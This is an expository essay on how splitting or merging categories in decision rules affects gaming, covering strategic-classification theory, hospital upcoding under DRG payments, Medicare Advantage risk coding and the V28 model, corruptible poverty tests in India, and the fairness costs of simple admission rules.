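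Merging reduces the data a designer needs. Zhang and Conitzer show that the number of past cases needed to learn a good manipulation-proof rule depends on the size of the largest set of inputs in which none can reach another, even through several moves. That set has two members for the three diagnosis codes, such as A and C, and only one for the chain of exam marks. But Lechner and Urner point out that needing little data doesn't help if every available rule is bad.

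How far people can move also matters when a designer learns one case at a time while using a public rule. Shao and colleagues report that, without randomisation, the designer's worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to the largest number of inputs any one person can present.

### When moving is costly

The designer can keep some distinctions if moving between cases costs something. For a yes-or-no decision, Zhang and Conitzer note that the graph can absorb these costs, because an arrow matters only if acceptance is worth more than the cost of the move. A designer can therefore remove arrows by making misreporting more expensive or by putting less at stake. With several possible outcomes, nobody will move from x to y as long as

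f(y) − f(x) ≤ c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is the cost of presenting y instead of x.

Suppose miscoding a visit costs every clinic £5 in paperwork. The payer can then pay £47.50 for A and £52.50 for B without giving any clinic a reason to miscode, and the squared error falls from 100 under the merged rule to about 56. If miscoding costs £10, the error falls to 25, and if it costs £20, the payer can pay the true costs in full. But to prevent all miscoding, the gap between the two payments can't exceed the lowest miscoding cost at any clinic. If a few clinics can miscode for nothing, the payer can stop them only by merging the codes and, judging by the earlier table, tolerating the miscoding may be more accurate.

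Payments can also differ along a long chain of cases if moving between them costs money. If each step costs £1 and the costs add up, payments can rise by £1 per step, so payments at the two ends of a 100-step chain can differ by £100. This doesn't work if a long move costs no more than a short one. If a forger charges £5 for any change to a record, payments can differ by at most £5 across the whole chain.

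### Equivalent content in safety audits

Regulators face the same problem when they measure how much harmful content an online platform recommends. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider an auditor who scores each item's harm from 0 to 1 and approves the platform if the average score of its recommendations is low enough. The platform can often get a lower score for the same harmful post by changing its caption, thumbnail or wording.

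Their proof that this makes direct scoring manipulable needs only two versions of one harmful post. Suppose one version scores 0.95 and the other 0.15. A platform that shows only the high-scoring version can cut its average score from 0.95 to 0.15 by switching to the other, even though users see equally harmful content.

Burnat and Davidson propose publishing a graph of equivalent versions, grouping the versions it links, and giving each one the highest score in its group. Switching between linked versions then leaves the score unchanged. They prove that this is the smallest correction that equalises scores within each group without lowering any. Using each group's average instead would also remove the incentive to switch, but it would lower the scores of versions that the detector had correctly flagged.

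The corrected score also limits how much harm a platform can hide. If the highest score in every harmful group is at least 0.85, a platform with an average score of 0.20 can devote at most 0.20/0.85, or about 24 per cent, of its recommendations to harmful content. Burnat and Davidson simulated a platform that maximises its own benefit while keeping its average score at or below 0.20. They used one hand-built catalogue and 500 random ones.

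| Scoring method | Platform's benefit, hand-built catalogue | Harmful share, hand-built catalogue | Average harmful share, random catalogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version separately | 0.820 | 100% | 100% |
| Group average | 0.683 | 14.6% | 26.6% |
| Group maximum | 0.672 | 7.4% | 11.6% |

These catalogues favour the correction because all the versions in a group are equally harmful by design, and every harmful group includes a version that the detector scores highly. The simulations show how the method works but don't measure how well it would do on a real platform.

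The grouping can be wrong. A chain of versions that each seem equivalent to the next can end up joining posts that differ in how harmful they are. Burnat and Davidson therefore add an allowance for labelling errors to the limit. With a highest score of 0.90 and an error rate of up to 18 per cent for each version, the limit on harmful content rises from 22 to 40 per cent. This maximum error rate has to hold for every version, because the platform could put all its recommendations into the one that the auditor had mislabelled.

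Stricter grouping is not necessarily safer. In one small example, a stricter standard of equivalence separated a harmful post from its low-scoring version. When each harmful group was represented by its highest score, the lowest of those scores fell from 0.85 to 0.10. A platform could then show only the low-scoring version, for an average of 0.10, and pass if the auditor accepts any average up to 0.20.

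### Offsetting consequences

Merging can also reduce gaming without removing every difference in outcomes. Fennell argues that people have less reason to manipulate a category if belonging to it brings both advantages and disadvantages. Larger and more varied categories are more likely to bring both.

Fennell's main example is insurance. When an insurer has to charge everyone the same price, people who know their risk is low tend to leave, which raises the price for those who remain and drives more people out. Economists call this adverse selection. Fennell suggests covering several risks together, since someone with a low risk of kidney disease may have a high risk of breast cancer.

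Suppose an insurer cannot tell its customers apart. Half expect yearly claims of £900 for one illness and £100 for another, and the other half expect the reverse. The insurer would have to charge £500 for a policy on only one illness to cover average claims, but customers who expect to claim £100 may not buy it. If they don't, the price has to rise to £900. A policy that covers both illnesses would cost £1,000, which is what every customer expects to claim, so nobody has to leave to avoid subsidising the others.

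Making categories last longer can have a similar effect. Some air travellers falsely describe their pets as assistance animals to avoid a fee. Fennell discusses a proposal that anyone who flies with an assistance animal once must bring it on every later flight, which would be a nuisance on business trips. She notes that a family could get around the rule by having a member who flies only on holiday make the claim, and that the rule would be unfair to people whose need for an animal varies.

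Coarseness can also protect the boundary of a category from gradual erosion. Fennell retells a puzzle by the economists Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff in which ten lawyers vote on the standard for becoming a partner at their firm. None of them meets the existing standard, so they first replace it with one that all ten meet. The strongest nine then vote to exclude the weakest, to improve the quality of the partners. The strongest eight vote to exclude the ninth, with support from the lawyer already excluded, who would like better colleagues. This continues until nobody qualifies, as under the original standard. If the standard could move only in large steps, the weaker lawyers would have a reason to vote together against each change.

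Fennell doesn't expect offsetting incentives to balance exactly, and she warns that a compromise category may serve none of its purposes well. She also sets out the case for splitting, which is that a rule that adjusts to every difference and prices it accurately leaves no boundary to exploit. An insurer that could measure each customer's risk of each illness could charge accordingly and wouldn't need to bundle. But this depends on being able to check the details, because where people can choose their own label, as with codes A and B, splitting only gives them more labels to choose from.

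The case for splitting a merged category is stronger when people can exploit the differences within it. Fennell gives the example of schemes that let developers build on wildlife habitat if they protect land elsewhere. A broad category of habitat makes trading easier, but it treats different kinds of land as interchangeable. A developer could then protect land at the edge of a habitat in return for building in the middle, where construction may do more damage.

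## Splitting and merging payment categories in health care

Public health insurers sort patients into categories to decide how much to pay for their care, and have tried both splitting and merging these categories. Since the 1980s, Medicare has paid hospitals a fixed sum for each stay, whatever the hospital spends. The sum depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group, a set of cases that should cost about the same to treat. Each group has a weight, which Medicare multiplies by the hospital's base rate. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2003) gives weights ranging from 0.09 for an allergic reaction to 22.8 for a liver transplant. A hospital with a base rate of $5,000 would receive $450 for the first and $114,000 for the second.

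Finer groups follow costs more closely, which gives hospitals less reason to avoid severe cases or skimp on their care. Germany had 845 groups when it adopted this system in 2005 and 1,245 by 2018, as regulators kept adjusting the groups to fit conditions in its hospitals.

But finer groups give hospitals more scope for upcoding, which means recording a more serious or better-paid condition than the patient has. The average weight of a Medicare admission rose from 1.13 in 1984 to 1.36 in 1996, as hospitals placed more patients in groups with higher weights. Some of those patients may really have been sicker. Dafny reports that a 1 per cent rise in the average weight adds $930 million a year to Medicare's payments.

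### One tariff or two

Many payment groups depend on the treatment as well as the diagnosis. Bäuml and Kümpel (2020), in *Hospital Responses to the Introduction of Reimbursements by Treatment Intensity*, calculate that treatment decisions brought German hospitals extra payment for 42 per cent of admissions in 2005. A hospital can therefore earn more by giving patients more treatment than they need, without misreporting anything.

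*DRG prospective payment systems* (Hafsteinsdottir and Siciliani, 2010) compares paying one tariff for a diagnosis with paying separate tariffs for surgery and for treatment without surgery. In the model, the insurer sets each tariff equal to the average cost that hospitals report, as many countries do, and hospitals care about money and patients. With two tariffs, a hospital always has an incentive to perform too much surgery. With a single tariff, it performs too little surgery if its concern for patients is weak enough compared with the cost of raising public money. Either error can be larger, so splitting the tariff may not be optimal.

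A simplified example shows why. Let surgery bring a patient an extra benefit worth b and cost the hospital an extra c, and let the insurer pay an extra g for it. If the hospital values each pound of patient benefit at α pounds, it operates when

αb + g > c.

With a single tariff, g is 0, so the hospital bears the whole extra cost but counts only part of the benefit. With two tariffs that each match costs, g equals c, so the hospital operates on anyone who benefits at all.

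Suppose that c is £4,000 and that b is spread evenly across patients from £0 to £10,000. Surgery is then worth its cost for 60 per cent of them. The table shows the average value per patient that each system loses through wrong decisions, ignoring the cost of raising public money.

| Hospital's value for £1 of patient benefit (α) | Patients operated on, one tariff | Loss per patient, one tariff | Patients operated on, two tariffs | Loss per patient, two tariffs |
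|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.80 | 50% | £50 | 100% | £800 |
| £0.50 | 20% | £800 | 100% | £800 |
| £0.40 | 0% | £1,800 | 100% | £800 |

The single tariff is better when hospitals care a good deal about their patients, and the split tariff when they care little. A smaller gap between the two tariffs can do better than either. If α is 0.5, an extra payment of £2,000 leads the hospital to operate on exactly the right patients. The insurer would have to know α to choose that figure, and setting tariffs equal to average costs would never produce it.

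### Hospitals that change the code

In 1988 Medicare changed the gaps between prices without changing the number of payment groups. Many groups came in pairs for the same condition. The better-paid group in each pair was for patients with complications or aged over 69, and the other was for younger patients without complications. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* reports that Medicare dropped the age test and recalculated the prices because an analysis had suggested that patients without complications cost about the same to treat at any age. The price of the upper group rose by 11 per cent on average, and that of the lower group fell by 6 per cent. If a pair had paid $5,000 and $4,000, changes of that size would have widened the gap from $1,000 to $1,790.

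Before the reform, a hospital gained nothing by recording a complication for a 75-year-old patient, because it already received the higher price based on the patient's age. Afterwards, the price for every patient in these groups depended on whether the hospital recorded a complication. Removing age left the rule with fewer inputs, but more money now depended on recorded complications, which hospitals could fake far more easily than a patient's age.

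Dafny (2005), the published version of the study, finds that hospitals responded mainly by upcoding. The reform changed prices substantially for 43 per cent of Medicare admissions, and the working paper estimates that upcoding brought hospitals an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. Hospitals upcoded more where the gap between the two prices was larger, and for-profit hospitals responded most strongly. Hospitals did not admit more patients with the better-paid diagnoses, and they generally did not treat those patients more intensively, although spending rose for planned admissions. They spent the extra income on care across all their patients.

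Even a physical measurement can be gamed this way. Since 2003, German hospitals have received more for premature babies with lower birth weights, and the payment jumps at eight thresholds. Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, use birth statistics from before and after the change to study how hospitals record weights near the thresholds. The working-paper version, *First Do No Harm. Then Do Not Cheat*, estimates that hospitals moved at least 12,000 babies into a lower weight class and gained over €100 million, roughly €8,000 per baby.

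Among babies of the same weight, hospitals were more likely to upcode the sicker ones, so staff may have used the recorded weight partly to recover costs that the payment system did not cover. The higher payments do not seem to have changed how hospitals treated the babies. Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann studied all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found no difference in the quantity or quality of care on either side of the thresholds. Messerle and Schreyoegg (2022) report that most studies of changes in hospital prices also find that hospitals respond mainly by changing their coding.

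### Hospitals that change the treatment

A reform of German stroke payments seems to be an exception. In 2005, the payment for a stroke patient did not depend on how intensively the hospital treated them. From 1 January 2006, hospitals received more if they provided a defined package of early scans, close monitoring and early rehabilitation. For the most common type of patient, the single payment of about €3,700 became two payments, €3,300 for ordinary treatment and €5,600 for intensive treatment. Across all types of stroke patient, the average difference between the two payments was about €2,200.

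Bäuml and Kümpel compared roughly 1,450 hospitals just before and just after the change. The share of stroke patients who received intensive treatment rose by 6.8 percentage points, from about 18 to 25 per cent. They found no matching change in deaths in hospital or in the share of patients who went on to rehabilitation or a nursing home. The data do not cover later disability, which the extra treatment could still have reduced.

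The researchers also tested whether hospitals had begun to treat less suitable patients, as the model predicts. They estimated each patient's suitability for intensive treatment from the decisions hospitals made in 2005, when payment did not depend on them. In hospitals that already offered intensive treatment, the average suitability of patients who received it fell from about 0.43 to 0.27 at the turn of the year. Among patients who received ordinary treatment, it fell from about 0.28 to 0.18.

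Moving borderline patients from ordinary to intensive treatment can lower both averages, but not the average for all patients. On these figures, that overall average was at least 0.28 before the change and at most 0.27 after it. Something else must also have changed, such as how hospitals recorded symptoms or how well a model built on 2005 data described patients in 2006. The evidence on suitability is therefore weaker than the evidence that hospitals reported more intensive treatment.

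Bäuml and Kümpel argue that the extra treatment was real. The number of recorded strokes did not rise, and faking the package would have meant faking electronic records of scans and therapy. Intensive treatment also became 3.9 percentage points more common among stroke patients with complex complications, for whom hospitals received no extra payment and so had no reason to lie. However, some hospitals may have started recording treatment they had previously given without noting it, and staff who had learned to use the code could have applied it to both groups. Bäuml and Kümpel consider this unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the rise also occurred in hospitals that were already using the code.

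Hospitals do not always respond to higher payments for treatment. Bäuml and Kümpel cite Gilman's 2000 study of extra payments for surgical procedures on American patients with HIV. Hospitals did not perform more of the procedures, perhaps because unnecessary surgery could have harmed the patients.

### Risk scores in Medicare Advantage

Under Medicare Advantage, Medicare pays private insurers to cover people who choose a private plan instead of traditional Medicare. The payment for each member depends on a risk score, which is 1 for someone whose expected costs equal the average in traditional Medicare. The score is the sum of coefficients for characteristics such as age and sex and for certain groups of diagnoses. Suppose the base payment is $1,000 a month and a member's score consists of 0.5 for age and sex, 0.3 for diabetes and 0.4 for heart failure. The plan receives $1,200 a month, and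 would receive $1,400 if it recorded another condition worth 0.2.

Medicare estimates the coefficients from patients in traditional Medicare, where most payments to doctors depend on the procedures they perform. These doctors have little incentive to record conditions other than the main reason for a visit. Private plans have a strong incentive to record every condition they can, so their members have higher scores than equally healthy people in traditional Medicare. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress on the programme, calls this difference coding intensity. It includes both real conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare would have left out and false or exaggerated ones. Medicare overpays in either case, because it applies coefficients estimated from traditional Medicare's records to plans that record more diagnoses.

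Estimates of the difference depend on the method. For 2019, one published estimate was 20 per cent, while MedPAC's was 10 per cent. When MedPAC (2024) used more complete data and treated new members and people on low incomes consistently across the two methods, the estimates became 11.6 and 12.4 per cent. MedPAC also cites at least eight independent studies, including Geruso and Layton (2020), as evidence that coding has always raised scores by more than Medicare's correction lowers them.

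Since 2018, that correction has cut every plan's scores by about 5.9 per cent, although coding intensity varies widely between insurers. In 2022, about half of the insurers, covering 18 per cent of members, had a coding intensity below the correction, so the cut left them underpaid. The other half still gained from their coding.

In 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the programme, was considering whether to estimate the coefficients from the private plans' own records. This would account for the plans' average coding habits. But MedPAC (2025) warned that it would not account for differences in coding between plans, so those that record the most diagnoses would keep their advantage over the others.

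### Merging severity levels in V28

The agency also tried to reduce what plans could gain from upcoding. It looked for conditions that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did, and asked clinicians whether doctors had wide discretion in diagnosing them. It then introduced a new version of the risk model, V28, which determined a third of each risk score in 2024, two-thirds in 2025 and all of it in 2026.

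V28 gives the same coefficient to three levels of diabetes: without complications, with chronic complications and with severe acute complications. It also gives a single coefficient to three levels of heart failure. A plan can no longer raise its payment by recording a more severe level within either set. V28 also removed the extra payment for protein-calorie malnutrition, angina, and a form of artery disease that causes leg pain during walking. Removing a condition is also a kind of merger, because a plan now receives the same payment for a patient with the condition as for an otherwise identical patient without it.

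In 2024, MedPAC expected V28 to reduce coding intensity by about 2 percentage points, partly because a 2014 revision that also removed some heavily coded conditions had reduced it by 2 to 2.5 points. The actual effect looks much larger. MedPAC (2026) compared 2024 scores under V28 and the previous version, V24, and found that coding intensity was 8.8 points lower under V28. The reduction was greatest for the insurers that had coded most intensively, which an equal cut to every score could not have achieved.

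The next table shows MedPAC's estimates of how much coding raises plan members' scores above those of comparable people in traditional Medicare, before and after the standard correction. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections, and rounding accounts for small discrepancies.

| Year | Share of score from V28 | Coding intensity | Excess after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | 17% | 10% |
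| 2024 | One-third | 14% | 8% |
| 2025 | Two-thirds | 12% | 6% |
| 2026 | All | 10% | 4% |

The remaining 4 per cent will cost Medicare about $22 billion in 2026. In its projection, MedPAC subtracts about 2.9 points for each third of V28 phased in. It adds 0.7 points a year because plans were still recording more diagnoses every year under the old model.

Some of the apparent improvement comes from new data. Two years earlier, MedPAC projected a coding intensity of 20 per cent for 2024; it now estimates 14 per cent. It expected the first third of V28 to remove about 0.7 points and now estimates about 2.9. The stronger effect of V28 explains only a little over 2 points of the 6-point difference. Correa and Patil also point out in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over* that MedPAC has revised its estimate of how quickly risk scores grow.

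### How much of the fall came from merging

The 8.8 points measure the combined effect of all the changes in V28, so MedPAC's comparison cannot show how much of the fall came from merging categories. V28 also dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes that had previously counted towards payment. It used more recent data on diagnoses and spending, which can change the value of every condition. It raised the number of payment categories from 86 to 115, so the model became finer overall even though it merged levels of diabetes and heart failure.

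The comparison may also be too early to show the lasting effect. Risk scores use diagnoses from the previous year, so the 2024 scores reflect what plans recorded in 2023, before V28 affected any payments. Plans had also spent years learning which diagnoses paid well under the old model. Correa and Patil report that companies now sell training and software for the new one, and that at least one insurer still had a coding intensity above 20 per cent under V28 in 2024. They expect plans to adapt, as plans did after the 5.9 per cent correction took full effect in 2018. Excess payments in 2018 and 2019 were among the lowest of the decade, but they then rose until 2022.

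Another change the agency proposed for 2027 shows how plans might do this. Insurers often review patients' medical records for diagnoses to add, and the agency wants to ignore any that an insurer has not linked to a particular visit. It estimates that this would reduce payments by about 1.5 per cent. MedPAC supports the change but expects a much smaller effect, because insurers could add the missing links. In the 2023 data, MedPAC could match 80 per cent of the unlinked reviews to a visit by the same patient on the same dates.

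### Underpayment for sicker patients

Merging severity levels can hurt the sickest patients and the plans that cover them. Suppose mild, moderate and severe diabetes add $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000 to a patient's yearly costs, and that 60, 30 and 10 per cent of diabetic patients have each level. A merged payment would be the average, $2,500. This is $1,500 too little for a severe case, which gives plans a reason to discourage these patients from enrolling. A plan whose diabetic members were 50 per cent mild, 30 per cent moderate and 20 per cent severe cases would lose an average of $200 a year on each of them.

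MedPAC replies that separate levels are also inaccurate when plans differ greatly in how they record them. In the example, if some plans record half of their mild cases as moderate, separate levels give them an average of $300 extra per diabetic member, while honest plans receive nothing extra. Under the merged payment, all plans with the same mix of patients receive the same amount, and Medicare's total bill is correct.

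Merging may still make payments for individual patients less accurate. When plans upcode half of the mild cases, the mean squared error is 450,000 with merged levels and 300,000 with separate levels. On this measure, merging would be better only if plans upcoded more than three-quarters of the mild cases. The case for merging here therefore depends on the total bill and on fair competition between plans, and it is weaker if underpaid plans start to avoid severe cases.

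After merging, a plan can still gain by recording diabetes in someone who doesn't have it, and the false diagnosis pays more. The plan now receives $2,500, a quarter more than the $2,000 it would have received before for recording a mild case.

MedPAC accepts that accuracy matters, and asks the agency to consider the effect on patients with the merged conditions before it merges any more. In V28, the agency merged only the lowest three of its six levels of heart failure. End-stage heart failure, mechanical heart devices and heart transplants still have their own categories. A plan would find it hard to claim a transplant or a mechanical heart device that a patient never received, so keeping these levels separate directs more money to very sick patients with little risk of upcoding.

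## How many criteria a rule should use

An extra criterion usually helps the designer predict quality, but somebody has to check it, and it gives agents another thing to change. Using fewer criteria doesn't always make a rule harder to game, though, as Medicare found when it stopped using patients' age in 1988.

Even without gaming, each new criterion adds less accuracy than the one before. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and each criterion equals quality plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The best prediction from k criteria then has a mean squared error of 1/(1 + k). A second criterion cuts the error from 0.50 to 0.33, while a tenth cuts it only from 0.10 to 0.09. If a criterion is worth checking only when it cuts the error by at least 0.02, the designer should stop at six.

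### A poverty test run by a corruptible official

Governments that lack reliable income records often identify the poor with a proxy means test, which uses things they can observe, such as land and household goods. Local officials usually apply the test, and some take bribes. Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues (2013) show in *Targeting with Agents* that using more indicators can then make targeting worse, because a test that predicts poverty more accurately may be harder to enforce.

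An invented example shows how this can happen. A district has 1,000 households, of which 400 are poor.

| Household | Poor | Not poor |
|---|---|---|
| Landless, low income | 340 | 60 |
| Landless, higher income | 20 | 80 |
| Owns land, low income | 40 | 100 |
| Owns land, higher income | 0 | 360 |

If the official honestly gives a welfare card to every landless household, 40 poor households miss out and 140 households that aren't poor get a card, for a total of 180 errors. Also requiring a low income reduces the errors to 120.

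Now suppose the official sells cards. Households that are not poor will pay up to 600 rupees for one, and poor households can't pay anything. An inspector has time to check one criterion for each cardholder, and the official pays a fine of 1,000 rupees for every violation the inspector finds. When land is the only criterion, the inspector catches every violation, so the official sells no cards. When there are two criteria, the inspector picks one at random and misses half of the households that fail only one. The expected fine for each sale to these households is 500 rupees, which is less than the bribe, so the official sells cards to 180 of them. Total errors rise to 300.

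The second criterion becomes useful again if the inspector checks both or the fine exceeds 1,200 rupees. The designer should therefore add a criterion only if they can also enforce it.

Niehaus and colleagues collected data on bribes and rule-breaking in India to look for signs of this trade-off. A Below Poverty Line card there gives households access to several welfare schemes. Less eligible households were less likely to have a card and paid larger bribes for one, as we would expect if officials took some risk by breaking the rules. But *Targeting with Agents* describes both effects as weak and violations as widespread, so the cards favoured the poor much less than the official rules required. Officials also made little use of their own knowledge of who was poor. According to BasisPoint Insight's *Bribes, Bureaucracy and the Case for a Universal Basic Income*, 75 per cent of respondents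 to an earlier survey in Karnataka reported paying a bribe for a card.

Niehaus and colleagues tested only conditions that must hold if the trade-off exists. Their evidence is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't establish that a shorter list of criteria would have reached more of the poor. Establishing that would require comparing longer and shorter lists.

### Fewer criteria or easier ones to check

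*The pursuit of simplicity* (Asri, Michaelowa and colleagues, 2022) makes such a comparison for Indian pensions for the elderly poor, using surveys from 2004–05 and 2011–12 that covered about 15,000 elderly people in seven states. Between the surveys, the central government replaced a vague requirement that pensioners be "destitute" with one that their household hold a Below Poverty Line card. Some states changed the number of criteria in their pension rules, some changed how easy the criteria were to check, and others changed both.

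Asri and colleagues counted the criteria in each state's rules and rated, from 1 to 8, how easily officials could verify the hardest one. Each extra point for verifiability was associated with a fall of 5.5 to 5.8 percentage points in the chance that an elderly person was eligible but received no pension. For Uttar Pradesh, which moved from 1 to 8, this implies a fall of at least 38.5 points. Removing one criterion was associated with a fall of 7 to 15 points, but this estimate was statistically weaker, and they do not consider it robust. Neither kind of simplification reduced the share of pensions that went to ineligible people, perhaps because nobody was monitoring the officials.

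The result for verifiability also has weaknesses. It rests on only seven states, and it loses statistical significance when Asri and colleagues control for the state government's ideology. The measure of wrongful exclusion also falls whenever a reform makes fewer people eligible, because it counts wrongly excluded people as a share of everyone old enough for a pension. The published averages imply that the eligible share fell from about 70 to 54 per cent, which would explain roughly half of the fall in wrongful exclusion. The researchers could control for the number of eligible people only approximately.

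The reforms also did not help more of the poor to get pensions. When the researchers measured poverty by household assets, easier criteria made no difference to who missed out. Holding a card had a correlation of only 0.29 with this measure. A pension official can check a card easily, but any mistakes or bribes in issuing cards then also affect who gets a pension.

A government can also drop every criterion and pay everyone. Batabyal (2025) argues in *Why Corruption Makes Universal Basic Income Better Than Targeted Welfares* that this reaches the poor better than targeting does in countries as corrupt as India. A universal payment leaves officials with no eligibility to sell, but spreads the money more thinly. In the example above, 59 per cent of cards go to poor households even when the official sells them under the two-criterion rule. A universal payment would give poor households only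 40 per cent of the money, although none of them would miss out.

### How gaming changes the complexity of a rule

A rule with more criteria can also fit its past data by luck, and so do badly on new cases. Computer scientists measure this danger with the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of cases for which a set of rules can produce every possible pattern of acceptances and rejections. A school that uses a cutoff on one exam can set it to pass or fail any single student. But no cutoff can fail the higher-scoring of two students and pass the other, so cutoffs on one exam have a VC dimension of 1. Linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of d inputs with a cutoff, have a VC dimension of d + 1.

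Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2023) define a strategic VC dimension in *PAC-learning for Strategic Classification*. It counts the patterns a set of rules can produce after agents have responded to them. They prove that the number of past cases sufficient to get within ε of the best rule's accuracy grows in proportion to this dimension divided by ε².

Gaming can make a complicated rule behave like a simple one. In the opening exam example, students would fake up to ten marks to pass. Suppose the school passes only those who present exactly 61, 73 or 88 marks, and students can lower their marks without effort. Everyone with an honest mark of 51 or more can present a 61, so the rule has the same effect as a cutoff at 61. Sundaram and colleagues prove that when costs follow a price scale, as in Hardt and colleagues' model, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2 for any set of rules.

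For linear rules with d inputs, the dimension is at most d + 1 if everyone faces the same costs of changing their inputs, so gaming does not increase the need for data. If costs vary from person to person, the dimension has no finite limit, even with two inputs. Using few criteria therefore doesn't prevent the problems that unequal gaming ability causes.

Curved rules behave differently from linear ones. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, study agents who can change their inputs by any combination that moves them a distance of up to α. Under a linear rule, gaming shifts the boundary between acceptance and rejection by α but keeps it straight, so the designer can compensate by moving it back. A curved boundary changes shape. If its curvature is κ, counted as positive where it bulges outwards from the accepted region, then at typical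 points its curvature after gaming is

κ/(1 + ακ).

Suppose the designer accepts everyone inside a circle of radius 2, which has a curvature of 1/2. If people can move a distance of α = 1, those up to one unit outside the circle can move into it, so the rule in effect accepts everyone inside a circle of radius 3, with a curvature of 1/3. A rule that accepts only a single point ends up accepting everyone within α of it. If everyone in a small rejected region can reach an accepted point, the rule in effect accepts the whole region.

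Some patterns of decisions are impossible once people game the rule, however flexible the rule is. Neural networks can approximate any pattern when nobody games them, but Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that they lose this ability under gaming. Gaming can raise the VC dimension of a set of rules or lower it, even from infinity to 0.

These results mostly describe how much data a designer needs. They give only limited support to simple rules because, as Lechner and Urner pointed out, a set of rules that needs little data may contain only bad ones. The results do show that distinctions finer than the distance people can move are pointless. A new criterion can still be worth adding if people can't change their results on it, since it may separate those who could otherwise imitate each other.

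### Testing two criteria together or in turn

A designer with several criteria must also decide whether agents have to meet them all at the same time. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) models a designer with two criteria who wants to accept as many qualified agents as possible without accepting any unqualified ones. Agents can change their attributes before each test, and larger changes are harder to make.

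Separate tests are easier to pass than joint ones because an agent can prepare for one at a time. For instance, a bank can buy liquid assets before a liquidity test, then sell them to improve its leverage ratio for the next test. It can't do this if it has to report both ratios together.

The best arrangement depends on whether agents really improve or only pretend to. Suppose a school wants pupils who know both maths and literature, and a pupil can learn enough of either subject but forgets it while studying the other. If the exams are months apart, the pupil can pass both without knowing both subjects at once. If the exams are on the same day, everyone who passes is qualified. Qiu and Shan prove that when agents invest in real improvement, testing both criteria together at the true standards gives the designer the best possible result.

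If agents can only fake their attributes, joint tests at the true standards let in unqualified agents who can manage to fake both. The designer must then raise the pass marks, which shuts out some qualified agents. Testing in a fixed, known order makes it easier for these qualified agents to pass. Qiu and Shan prove that strict tests in a fixed order are best in this case.

Their model shows that adding a criterion may achieve little if agents can meet it after they have stopped meeting the first. The model always has two criteria, so it doesn't establish when a designer should drop one.

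### How simple rules can hurt disadvantaged groups

Fairness is the strongest argument against using few criteria. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, call a rule simple if it groups people who match on some features and gives everyone in a group the group's average score. Short decision trees and rules that drop criteria are both simple in this sense. They judge a rule by its efficiency (the average quality of the people it admits) and its equity (the share of those people who come from a disadvantaged group).

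In the model, group membership has no effect on quality among people whose other features are the same. However, fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the features that produce high quality, and the gap widens as quality rises.

| Applicant | Quality | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good grades, strong essay | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Good grades, weak essay | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Poor grades, strong essay | 40 | 10 | 20 |
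| Poor grades, weak essay | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The college has 50 places. If it looks only at grades, it fills them by lottery from the 100 applicants with good grades. The students it admits have an average quality of 88, and 20 per cent of them are disadvantaged.

The college could instead first admit the ten disadvantaged applicants who have both good grades and strong essays, then fill the other 40 places by lottery from the remaining applicants with good grades. This raises average quality to 89.3 and the disadvantaged share to 29 per cent. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that is at least as good on both measures however many people the college admits, and better on both for some number of places.

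Using all the information isn't always fairer. If the college read every essay and chose at random among the 70 applicants with good grades and strong essays, average quality would be 100 but only 14 per cent of its students would be disadvantaged. The improved rule works by treating the two groups differently, which the law may forbid. In some cases the only improvement also requires a lottery between applicants with identical features.

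Their second result is that leaving out a criterion can create an incentive to favour one group over another. Among applicants with good grades, the advantaged have an average quality of 90 and the disadvantaged 80, because fewer of the disadvantaged have strong essays. A college that wants the best students but ignores essays therefore has a reason to prefer advantaged applicants with the same grades. It would have no such reason if it read the essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite an experiment by Agan and Starr that fits this argument, in which racial gaps in employers' responses to job applications grew after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

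If the designer can use only a few criteria, group membership may even be more useful than a real qualification. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which people qualify if they meet at least two of three criteria. Advantaged people have a 90 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, disadvantaged people have a 10 per cent chance, and the two groups are the same size. If an employer hires half of the applicants by checking one criterion, 91 per cent of its hires will be qualified. If it ignores all three criteria and hires only from the advantaged group, 97 per cent will be qualified.

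A difference in averages between the groups is not enough for these results to hold. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which the disadvantaged group has lower average quality but, among people with the same value of one feature, does better than the other group. In this example, a simple rule based on that feature and group membership cannot be improved on both measures.

### When applicants can fake the extra criterion

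Kleinberg and Mullainathan treat people's features as fixed, so nobody in their model can game the rule. If applicants can pay someone to write a strong essay, the comparison between the college's options changes.

| Essays the college uses | Who can fake them | Average quality | Disadvantaged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody needs to | 88 | 20% |
| Disadvantaged applicants' only | Nobody | 89.3 | 29% |
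| Disadvantaged applicants' only | Disadvantaged applicants | 86 | 40% |
| Everyone's | Nobody | 100 | 14% |
| Everyone's | Advantaged applicants | 91 | 11% |
| Everyone's | Everyone | 88 | 20% |

When applicants can fake essays, the rule that improved both measures may no longer do so. If all ten disadvantaged applicants with good grades and weak essays fake strong ones, the college admits them first, and average quality falls below what it would be using grades alone. The rule still improves both measures if no more than four of the ten fake their essays.

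If everyone can fake an essay, the college gets the same results as it would without one, and applicants waste their money. Dropping the essay then harms neither advantaged nor disadvantaged applicants. If only advantaged applicants can pay for help, the essay still raises the average quality of admitted students, but it nearly halves the share who are disadvantaged, so dropping it would make admissions fairer. When nobody can fake an essay, dropping it makes admissions less fair to the strongest disadvantaged applicants.

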